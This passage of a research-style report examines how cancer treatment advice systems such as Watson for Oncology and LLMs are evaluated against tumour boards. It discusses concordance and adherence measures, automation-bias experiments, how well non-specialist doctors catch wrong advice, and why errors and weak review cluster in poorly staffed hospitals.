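Many of the disagreements came from differences between New York and local practice. Choi and colleagues gave a reason for each of the 38 stomach cancer cases in which the board's choice was not among Watson's green options. In 19 of them, the board chose S-1, a chemotherapy drug common in Korea but not in the United States, while Watson recommended chemoradiation or a different drug combination. In 11 more, all metastatic cancers with the HER2 marker, Korea's national insurance didn't cover the combinations Watson recommended. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused an uninsured drug because of its cost. The researchers traced only two disagreements to a medical history that Watson had not taken into account. One of these patients had a single bone metastasis, and the board chose radiation where Watson recommended drugs.

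The colorectal study by Kim and colleagues shows that two parties can disagree while both follow the same guidelines. The board's choices fitted the American NCCN guidelines in 97.1% of cases, and Watson's did in 88.4% (the abstract's figure) or 92.8% (a table in the paper). Yet the board's choice was among Watson's green options less than half the time. The guidelines allow several regimens for the same patient, and Watson ranked them differently from the Korean doctors. For instance, it tended to rank older regimens above those containing the newer drugs oxaliplatin and bevacizumab.

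Watson's advice may even have been better than the clinicians' for some patients. For stage II colon cancers with a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability, Watson recommended regular monitoring without chemotherapy, whereas most clinicians would give chemotherapy if there were other signs of high risk. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which fluorouracil, the standard drug, did not benefit these patients. In a concordance study, such a case still counts against the software.

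Agreement rates for Chinese lung cancer patients vary almost as widely as those from different countries. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, found 73.3% agreement among 165 patients with advanced disease in Beijing. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites another Chinese review that found 96.9% agreement, with cost the main reason for disagreement. In Hunan, 34 of the 51 disagreements were about timing. Watson recommended radiation and chemotherapy together, while the hospital gave one after the other because its doctors thought Chinese patients were often too weak to tolerate both at once. Another seven arose because the hospital used two Chinese drugs, icotinib and Endostar, instead of foreign ones.

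Liu and colleagues calculated that agreement would have reached 93% if Watson had offered these local treatments. They cite evidence that the Chinese drugs work as well as the foreign ones. But they didn't compare survival between the two schedules, so the local schedule could have been better for some of the 34 patients and worse for others.

The same hospital treated a patient with stage III lung cancer who also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemoradiation. The doctors feared that this would make the tuberculosis spread rapidly and might quickly kill the patient, so they treated the infection first. In the concordance rate, this case counts the same as one in which a patient received icotinib instead of an equivalent drug.

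Konyang University Hospital in South Korea drew conclusions from both agreement and disagreement with Watson. According to Korea Biomedical Review, the hospital had used Watson for 279 patients, and its advice matched the doctors' in more than 90% of cases overall but only 50% of stomach cancer cases. The report interpreted the low figure as a sign that Korean doctors were ahead of Watson in a disease they see often. The hospital also said that Watson clearly provided optimal treatment. Without an independent standard, neither agreement nor disagreement can show whether the advice was right. The stomach cancer figure also came from only six matches in 12 patients, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

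### The blinded comparison at Bumrungrad

Oncologists at Bumrungrad, UB Songdo's parent hospital in Bangkok, went further and judged whether each treatment was acceptable. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) covered 276 patients with breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer whom the hospital had treated between January 2017 and July 2018. The treating doctors had made their decisions without seeing Watson's advice. Nurses later entered the cases into the software, and an oncologist checked the entries. The researchers then paired each treatment given with a green option from Watson. Some patients contributed more than one pair, and 313 pairs remained after exclusions.

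If the two treatments were identical, the researchers recorded a match and did not have them reviewed. Otherwise, they hid which treatment came from Watson, shuffled the pairs and gave them to a panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital. The panel rated a treatment as acceptable if it followed Bumrungrad's own practice.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 | 53% |
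| Different but equally acceptable | 21 | 7% |
| Both acceptable, panel preferred Watson's | 18 | 6% |
| Both acceptable, panel preferred the hospital's | 14 | 4% |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 | 15% |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 | 6% |
| Both unacceptable | 28 | 9% |

A plain count of matches would have given 53% agreement. The panel judged both treatments acceptable in 53 of the 147 pairs that differed, and at least one unacceptable in the other 94 (30% of all pairs). Watson's option was unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's treatment in 47 (15%). The panel also found mistakes by the treating doctors, which a concordance study would have counted against Watson. One woman with a large breast tumour had received only a hormone-blocking drug, but the panel thought she needed chemotherapy, as Watson had recommended.

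Agreement was lowest at stage IV, where the two treatments were identical or both acceptable in 63.2% of pairs, compared with 70.0% at stage I, 73.1% at stage II and 81.6% at stage III. Only Watson's option was unacceptable in 24 of the 117 stage IV pairs, and only the hospital's was in seven. For stage IV breast cancer, the treatments were identical or both acceptable in only nine of 23 pairs. Suwanvecho and colleagues warn that groups this small can't support firm conclusions.

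Some of the panel's objections were about safety. For a 75-year-old with stage II lung cancer, it rejected the chemotherapy Watson recommended as too toxic for the patient's age. In a stage IV lung cancer case, it objected to bevacizumab because of the risk of bleeding and the higher cost. For a very frail woman with stage IV breast cancer, it rejected both treatments because it judged that she couldn't tolerate any drug therapy of this kind.

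Other objections had little to do with safety, so the 24% is not a rate of harm. The panel could judge a treatment unacceptable just because Bumrungrad did things differently. It also met in 2019, when some treatments from 2017 and 2018 were already out of date, which probably explains some of the 28 pairs in which it rejected both treatments.

The design could also have made Watson look safer than it was. The researchers included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand. They accepted the 166 identical pairs without review, so they would have missed any mistake that the doctor and Watson both made. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors. The study is still more informative than the concordance studies, because it separates differences in preference from treatments that experienced oncologists would refuse to give.

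### Two systems with the same score

Hagen reports in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* that Watson's green or orange options matched the tumour board's choice in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases at Manipal Hospital in India. IBM's Andrew Norden told Fierce Biotech, in *Study*, that the research was not meant to prove either the machine or the doctors right, but he thought the 90% validated the system as useful. It may well have been useful to Manipal's oncologists, but the same percentage could mean something quite different to a hospital without oncologists, as an invented example shows.

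Suppose a hospital without specialists is choosing between two treatment advice systems. The makers tested each on 100 patients at a cancer centre, and each matched the tumour board in 90 cases, so both makers can truthfully advertise 90% concordance. The first system's ten disagreements were all harmless. It chose a different but equally effective drug for six patients, and for four it reversed the order of two treatments without affecting the result. Seven of the second system's disagreements were similarly harmless. In the other three, it recommended a drug that weakens the heart for a woman with heart failure, a full dose of a kidney-damaging drug for a man whose kidneys were failing, and immediate chemoradiation for a patient with active tuberculosis.

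At the cancer centre the difference hardly matters, because an oncologist would reject all three dangerous recommendations. Suppose that the hospital without oncologists treats 200 similar patients a year and its doctors follow every recommendation. Six patients a year would then receive a dangerous treatment with the second system, and none with the first. If the doctors recognised a third of the dangerous recommendations, perhaps because the heart failure was obvious, four patients would still receive a dangerous treatment.

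A third system with 95% concordance could be worse than either if all five of its disagreements were dangerous. If the tumour board is always right, the hospital can conclude from 90% concordance only that between zero and ten of the 100 recommendations were dangerous. If the board sometimes makes mistakes, more than ten could be dangerous, because when the board and the software make the same mistake, it counts as a match.

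Small studies can miss dangerous advice. If a system makes a dangerous recommendation for one patient in 100, there is about a 50% chance that none will appear in a sample of 69, the number of patients in the Korean colorectal study. To estimate how often such advice occurs, specialists would have to review every recommendation in a much larger sample, including those that matched the specialists' choices, and judge what would happen to the patient if a doctor followed it.

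Studies can also look at patient outcomes. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined the link between agreement and prognosis in stomach cancer. Even when such a link exists, it is hard to interpret, because patients whose treatment differs from the software's advice often have other illnesses or can't afford the recommended drug, as the Korean and Chinese studies showed. These patients might do worse whatever the software recommends.

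### What near-total adherence measures

Measuring concordance requires a specialist who decides independently, so a hospital without specialists can't measure it on its own patients. It can measure adherence, the share of recommendations that clinicians follow after seeing them. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages that seem better when higher.

How much adherence reveals about accuracy depends on whether clinicians treat good and bad advice differently. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *g* the share of good ones that clinicians follow and *b* the share of wrong ones that they follow. Then:

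adherence = (1 − *e*) × *g* + *e* × *b*

Suppose the oncologists at one hospital follow 95% of good recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of the advice is wrong, adherence will be about 91%. If 25% is wrong, adherence will fall to about 76%, and somebody will probably ask why. At a second hospital, the doctors can't tell good advice from bad and follow 98% of both. Adherence there will be 98% whether 5% or 25% of the advice is wrong.

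Real generalists fall somewhere between these cases, but the closer adherence gets to 100%, the fewer recommendations they can have rejected. The nearly 100% adherence reported from UB Songdo means that doctors there trusted the software or had nothing better to go on. If Watson's green options there had been of the same quality as those the Bangkok panel reviewed, the panel would have found about a quarter of the treatments unacceptable, and adherence would still have been nearly 100%. This is only an illustration, because the Mongolian hospital had different patients and used a modified version of the system.

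### Language models and tumour boards

Researchers now run similar tests on LLMs, and how they count agreement matters just as much. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* (2026) describes a blinded study at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. A tumour board and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 or GPT-5, considered the same 106 cases in parallel. They agreed fully on the main clinical question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Concordance could therefore be reported as 55% or 88%, depending on whether partial agreement counts.

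Full agreement was much more common on whether treatment should aim at a cure or at relief (84.6%), but weaker on the choice of drugs. When the answers agreed only partly, the assessors preferred ChatGPT's more often than the board's (19.8% of all cases against 13.2%), which is another reason not to treat the board's choice as the correct answer. The study mainly measured agreement, and the ESMO article mentions no count of harmful recommendations.

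The gap between broad aims and specific drugs was wider in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, which covers 17 real patients and two small LLMs run on the hospital's own computers. The board made its decisions before seeing the models' answers. One model's answers matched the board's on whether to aim for a cure in 94% of cases, but on the first treatment in only 35%. A general physician needs the specific treatment because that is what goes on the order. For one patient, the model pointed out a follow-up examination that nobody had done, and the board changed its recommendation. Board members also rated the models' answers for medical adequacy on a six-point scale. These ratings come closer to a safety check than counting matches does, although a good average could hide one dangerous answer.

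Specialists don't always agree with one another. In *The imitation game* (2025), researchers gave four LLMs five difficult cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and compared the answers with those of tumour boards at 21 sarcoma centres. They asked each model about each case 21 times. The models matched the most common human recommendation in only one to three of the five cases (20% to 60%). But the boards' recommendations varied widely, so an LLM that matched one centre would have disagreed with others. The models also gave inconsistent answers to most of the cases, so a doctor who asked twice might have received two different plans. The researchers saw occasional suggestions that could have harmed a patient, which the agreement rates alone would not have revealed.

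Developers have since replaced the models used in these studies with stronger ones, which may agree with boards more often. Common treatments would still inflate the score. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas, LLMs agreed with the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time.

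Agreement can also hide cases where the board and the model both depart from guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compares the recommendations of ChatGPT and a tumour board with German guidelines in 30 cases. Both followed the guidelines fully in 17. Where the board departed from them, ChatGPT was more likely to do so too, which the researchers attribute to complex cases that leave room for judgement. A board that has discussed a frail patient may have good reasons for an exception. A physician who gets the same exception from ChatGPT can't assume that those reasons, or any others, apply to their own patient.

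Caution can lower a model's agreement with specialists. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compares advice from two LLMs with a tumor board's decisions. One agreed substantially with the board, while the other was more cautious and agreed less. A hospital that ranked them by agreement would choose the first, even though the second might be safer for a general physician with no oncologist to call.

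## Whether non-specialists can catch wrong advice

A hospital without oncologists can't tell from concordance or adherence how many dangerous recommendations reach its patients, but it still has a doctor who reads each recommendation before signing the order. The protection this doctor provides depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the doctor rejects or corrects.

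Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes users less likely to catch wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers two explanations: users may overlook signs of an error, or they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. A general physician who thinks this about cancer software will often be right, so deferring to it is a reasonable habit, but one that is hard to drop for the one patient whose recommendation is wrong.

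### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct advice. A doctor who rejected all advice would have a catch rate of 100% but would be useless as a reviewer.

Suppose two doctors each review 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. The first decides by coin toss and rejects five of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. The second rejects five of the wrong ones and two of the right ones. Both have a catch rate of 50%. The first doctor follows 50 recommendations, of which five (10%) are wrong, the same share as before the review. The second follows 93, of which five (about 5%) are wrong. Adherence is 50% for the first doctor and 93% for the second, so an inspector who took low adherence as a sign of careful review would rate the doctor who tossed a coin more highly.

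More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of right recommendations that the clinician rejects. Then:

wrong share of the advice followed = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

When *c* equals *r*, the result is *e*. Review makes the advice clinicians follow safer only if they reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones.

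Rejecting a wrong recommendation helps the patient only if the doctor has a better one. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared ear doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's answer. The doctors, who ranged from junior residents to professors, initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was correct 95.9% of the time when they accepted its answer and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. The professors rejected it more often than the residents did, but they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they overruled it.

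Experts seem more prone to ignoring correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the software. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites similar research in which experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice, while novices were easier to mislead. Low adherence to AI advice among specialists can therefore reflect a good deal of misplaced confidence.

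### The health workers in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the two Nigerian clinics. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients. The worker questioned and examined each patient, then wrote a plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and drugs. The clinic's record system sent the note to an LLM, and the worker read its feedback and wrote a second version. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient from scratch and decided on the treatment. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician graded the worker's two plans without knowing which one the LLM had influenced.

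Until 25 February, a software fault always put the unassisted plan first, so the researchers analysed the physicians' grades only for the 491 patients seen after that date. They used all 660 patients for comparisons that didn't depend on opinion, such as comparisons with laboratory results.

The LLM's advice never determined anyone's treatment, because the health workers ordered no tests and gave no drugs, and the physicians treated every patient without using the feedback. The researchers had also trained the workers to regard the LLM as possibly flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians had to handle the software's alerts while treating their own patients.

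After reading the LLM's feedback, the workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. The LLM suggested an average of 3.75 changes per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. At first sight, the workers seem to have known which suggestions to ignore.

The researchers had another LLM, GPT-5, compare each suggestion with the physician's own plan for that patient. Overall, 53% of the suggestions would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Among the suggestions that workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer and 35% still moved it further away. Workers' choices had mainly reduced the share of suggestions with no clear direction.

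The study's average counts also allow a calculation of how often workers followed each kind of suggestion:

| Suggestion about | Followed when it led towards the physician's plan | Followed when it led away |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care instructions and other advice | 34% | 11% |
| The patient's history and examination | 24% | 23% |

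Overall, the workers rejected 66% of the wrong suggestions, if every suggestion that led away from the physician's plan is counted as wrong. But they also rejected 63% of the suggestions that would have helped, so their review added almost nothing. They did somewhat better on prescriptions, rejecting 65% of the unhelpful suggestions and 48% of the helpful ones. On laboratory tests they did hardly better than chance.

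These rates are approximate. The physicians sometimes made mistakes, so a departure from their plan could have been harmless or even an improvement. GPT-5 also labeled which suggestions the workers had followed, and some of those labels may be wrong.

The workers reported after 95% of consultations that the LLM had helped them provide better care, and they reported an LLM error in only 0.5%. Yet when their time in the study ended, 10 of 18 agreed that its feedback had contained errors. Having to write an explanation for each error may have discouraged them from reporting errors during consultations. A clinic that relied only on staff reports would have concluded that the LLM almost never made errors.

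One worker made a mistake that fits neither kind of failure, accepting sound advice but carrying it out wrongly. The LLM had advised confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment. The worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck.

### Why reviewers of the notes saw more improvement

The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans. With the LLM's help, this figure fell by less than one percentage point, which is compatible with no change. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that lacked needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. In about half of cases, they expected equal harm from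 both versions of the plan. The LLM may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, roughly one in 100, but this result was borderline statistically significant.

Laboratory results were similar. With the LLM's help, workers dropped 30 malaria tests on patients who didn't have malaria. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each detected the condition.

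Three academic doctors in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training, judged the LLM's help more favourably than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed the records of 59 patients, and two of them rated each plan. They found an error in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the LLM's help reduced that by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians had found an error in 93% of the unassisted plans and a reduction of under four points, which could have been due to chance.

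The researchers read the cases and found that much of the difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM had prompted workers to do more about it, and the academics expected greater benefit from this than the physicians did. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up more intensive treatment or that it would help with the problem they had come in for.

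A reviewer who works from notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms and test results, but can't notice a symptom that nobody wrote down. An LLM also works from the written note, so it is good at making a plan look complete on paper. The academics could also read the physician's note and the test results, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The academics' 16 points also don't apply to the clinics' patients in general, because the researchers had picked 59 patients for whom the on-site physician considered the unassisted plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The disagreement is still a warning for hospitals that send records to a distant specialist to check whether their software is working, because the specialist may see improvements that a doctor at the bedside would not.

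Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor notes caused the LLM's unhelpful suggestions. They replaced each worker's description of the patient with the physician's, left the worker's plan as it was and asked the LLM again. Its suggestions about tests improved, but those about prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the physician's observations, it made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

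### Physicians given planted errors

The health workers in Kano had no medical degree. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested qualified physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of invented patients). They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The other half received the original recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then marked the answers. According to the trial's registry record, as Syfrah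 (2025) reproduces it, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points. Other plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps earned fewer points.

| Measure | Original advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

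These averages cover all six vignettes, including the three without planted errors. If those three were unaffected and all six were equally difficult, the second group would have given the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases. This figure does not measure how often physicians caught the errors, because some of the correct answers presumably came from physicians who never saw them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

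The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit that the other group got from correct advice. In principle, the physicians who received the planted errors might have done just as badly without ChatGPT. The results show that 20 hours of training didn't enable physicians to make up for bad advice, but not how much of the gap was due to automation bias. A later trial tested whether a nudge could reduce the problem.

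Two other experiments did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In one that Physician's Weekly reported, they made the correct diagnosis 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Adding explanations of the predictions reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that improvement could be due to chance.

In the other experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. They chose correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced this loss of accuracy overall, but clinicians then left more patients without treatment they needed. Wrong advice can therefore lead to worse treatment decisions than no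 advice, at least for this illness and under experimental conditions.

### Whether doctors learn from results

A physician who can't judge a recommendation in advance might still learn from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, slightly more than a quarter of whom worked in general medicine.

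The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, and an AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

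| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

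In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients the AI had labelled less sensitive. Their average rating of the drug for this group was almost exactly right, but they overrated it for the other group. In the second experiment, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and came to believe it worked.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. This gap would have made the AI's label seem correct, but it arose only because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To discover this, a physician would have had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups. Judging how well the drug worked also required untreated patients,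 and the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did, so the recovery rates did not support the AI's labels. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher in the group that the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI were not significantly linked to how often they gave the drug, so choosing a sceptical doctor as the hospital's reviewer may not solve the problem.

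Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to clinics. Their physicians had no patient histories or test results and knew nothing about how the AI worked. Many may have assumed that someone had already validated it, which would have made following its advice fairly sensible. But the disease was invented, so none of the participants could be specialists in it, and all were in a similar position to a general physician reading advice on an unfamiliar cancer.

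The experiment was easier than cancer care in one important respect. The physicians saw each result immediately, for 60 patients with the same disease. A general physician may see only a few patients a year with a particular cancer and stage, and may wait years to learn whether the cancer has come back.

### Specialists and non-specialists with the same advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and non-radiologists the same advice on chest X-rays, some of it wrong. The non-radiologists were internal medicine and emergency physicians, who look at X-rays in their work but are less trained to read them.

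| When the advice was wrong | Radiologists | Internal medicine and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Always gave the wrong diagnosis | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected all of the wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Specialist training helped, but less than one might expect. More than a quarter of the radiologists missed every error, while about one in six of the other physicians caught them all. Some physicians who missed errors might have misread the X-ray even without advice, so the figures don't measure the effect of the advice alone.

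The labelled source of the advice made little difference. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Accuracy was significantly worse with wrong advice under either label. General physicians' difficulty therefore goes beyond trusting machines too much, since a colleague's mistaken letter could mislead them in the same way.

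A mammography study shows the benefit of experience more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

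The three groups differed substantially only when the advice was wrong. A hospital that tested software only on cases where the advice was good could easily conclude that junior doctors used it as safely as senior ones. Even the least experienced readers in this study were radiologists, and general physicians might have done worse.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern in radiography. Correct feedback improved students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as the 13.4 for all participants. Wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

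Non-specialists can still benefit overall if the software is usually right. Given the gains and losses in the radiography study, students' average accuracy would have improved as long as the AI was correct in more than about 42% of cases. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found that non-specialists gained from correct advice, whereas the radiologists were already accurate on most cases and had less room to improve. But an average gain in accuracy can hide serious harm, because the damage from a few wrong treatments may outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones.

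### How far the results apply to cancer treatment

Almost none of the clinicians in these studies were choosing chemotherapy. Those in Kano dealt with outpatient complaints, the Pakistani physicians and the radiologists were making diagnoses, and Vinas and colleagues invented both the disease and the drug. No published experiment appears to have given oncologists and general physicians the same wrong chemotherapy recommendation, so the rate at which general physicians catch wrong cancer advice is unknown.

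Non-specialists could well catch wrong treatment advice less often than in the X-ray experiment. A general physician can't recheck a regimen the way an emergency physician can look at an X-ray again, and questioning a recommendation, as Taewoo Kang did with the taxane, takes knowledge of the disease.

The catch rate probably also depends on the type of error. Suppose ten wrong recommendations reach a general physician. Four are dangerous because the patient has another illness, such as heart failure, and six are wrong for the stage of the cancer. The physician might catch three of the four and none of the six. The overall catch rate would be 30%, but the hospital would be fairly well protected against the first type of error and unprotected against the second. The workers in Kano similarly filtered suggestions about prescriptions better than those about tests.

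Doctors may catch more wrong advice in practice than in experiments. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, whereas a doctor planning chemotherapy may have days to read a guideline or call someone. Participants in the later X-ray study also knew that their answers would not affect real patients, and a doctor about to give someone toxic drugs has more reason to check.

Other features of practice could make detection worse. People in an experiment generally know that someone is evaluating them, and the researchers made errors common. Half of the recommendations were wrong for one group in Pakistan, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammography study. A doctor whose software has given sensible advice for the last 50 patients has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

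Evidence from real clinics is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no systematic differences between the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments and those of doctors who had not, and took this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting its conclusions. But the doctors were specialists and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show what a general physician would do with a wrong recommendation.

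To test whether non-specialists can catch wrong advice, researchers could give oncologists and general physicians the same past cases, with some of the chemotherapy recommendations changed to wrong ones, and count how many wrong and right recommendations each group rejected. Doing this with patients under treatment would be unethical. The researchers would need to include errors in cancer stage and drug regimen as well as obvious drug hazards, and to ask each doctor what treatment they would give instead.

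## Why errors and weak review tend to fall in the same hospitals

A hospital whose doctors rarely catch wrong advice could still be safe if its software were rarely wrong. There is reason to expect the opposite, that the software will be wrong most often where review is weakest. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Advice is wrong more often when a hospital's patients, drugs and records differ from those the system was built on.
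2. Hospitals without specialists differ more in these ways, and more often lack the pathology, staging or molecular results the system needs.
3. Their staff catch fewer errors.
4. Their errors come to light later, because follow-up is thin and an incident report needs someone who recognises the error.

### Two invented hospitals

Error rates and catch rates combine in a short formula:

wrong advice acted on per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

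The error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose hospital A has oncologists, hospital B has none, and both treat the same number of patients. All the rates below are invented.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong advice acted on per 1,000 patients | 10 | 80 | 45 |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average share of errors missed gives an estimate of 1,000 × 0.075 × 0.5 = 37.5 uncaught errors. The true average is 45. The estimate is too low because the hospital with more errors also catches a smaller share of them. If the hospital with 10% errors caught 80% of them and the one with 5% caught 20%, the true average would be 30, and the estimate would be too high.

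An estimate from well-staffed hospitals alone is much more misleading. A developer who tested the system only at hospital A would find 10 cases per 1,000 patients, an eighth of the number at hospital B. Correcting for only one difference between the hospitals still gives too low an estimate. The formula gives 20 with B's error rate and A's catch rate, and 40 with A's error rate and B's catch rate.

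The formula counts a harmless error the same as a fatal one, and it applies a single catch rate to every kind of error.

### Advice on unfamiliar patients

Most of the evidence that software does worse in new settings comes from programs that read medical images. In all six studies in the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, the program did worse on outside patients than in its original tests. One program's specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while another program's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* describes software for reading cervical smears that a company claimed had a specificity of at least 63.5%. An independent study found 12%, partly because the laboratories prepared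 and scanned their slides differently.

A model trained in Singapore to detect diabetic eye disease remained effective on patients in Zambia, according to *From theoretical models to practical deployment*. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* found that models consistently lost accuracy in poorer countries, but often not much. A model will therefore probably lose some accuracy in a poorer country, but a hospital needs local validation (a test on its own patients, drugs and records) to learn how much. Such tests are rare in poor countries. Of the several hundred studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, 144 tested a model on outside data, and almost none of those came from low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

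Language is an easy difference to test in LLMs because researchers can present the same case in two languages. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, GPT-4o diagnosed rare diseases about equally well in ten languages, but all ten are common on the web. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared six models in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. For models small enough to run locally, raters judged answers harmful in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. The one frontier model (among the most capable available) gave no harmful answers in either language.

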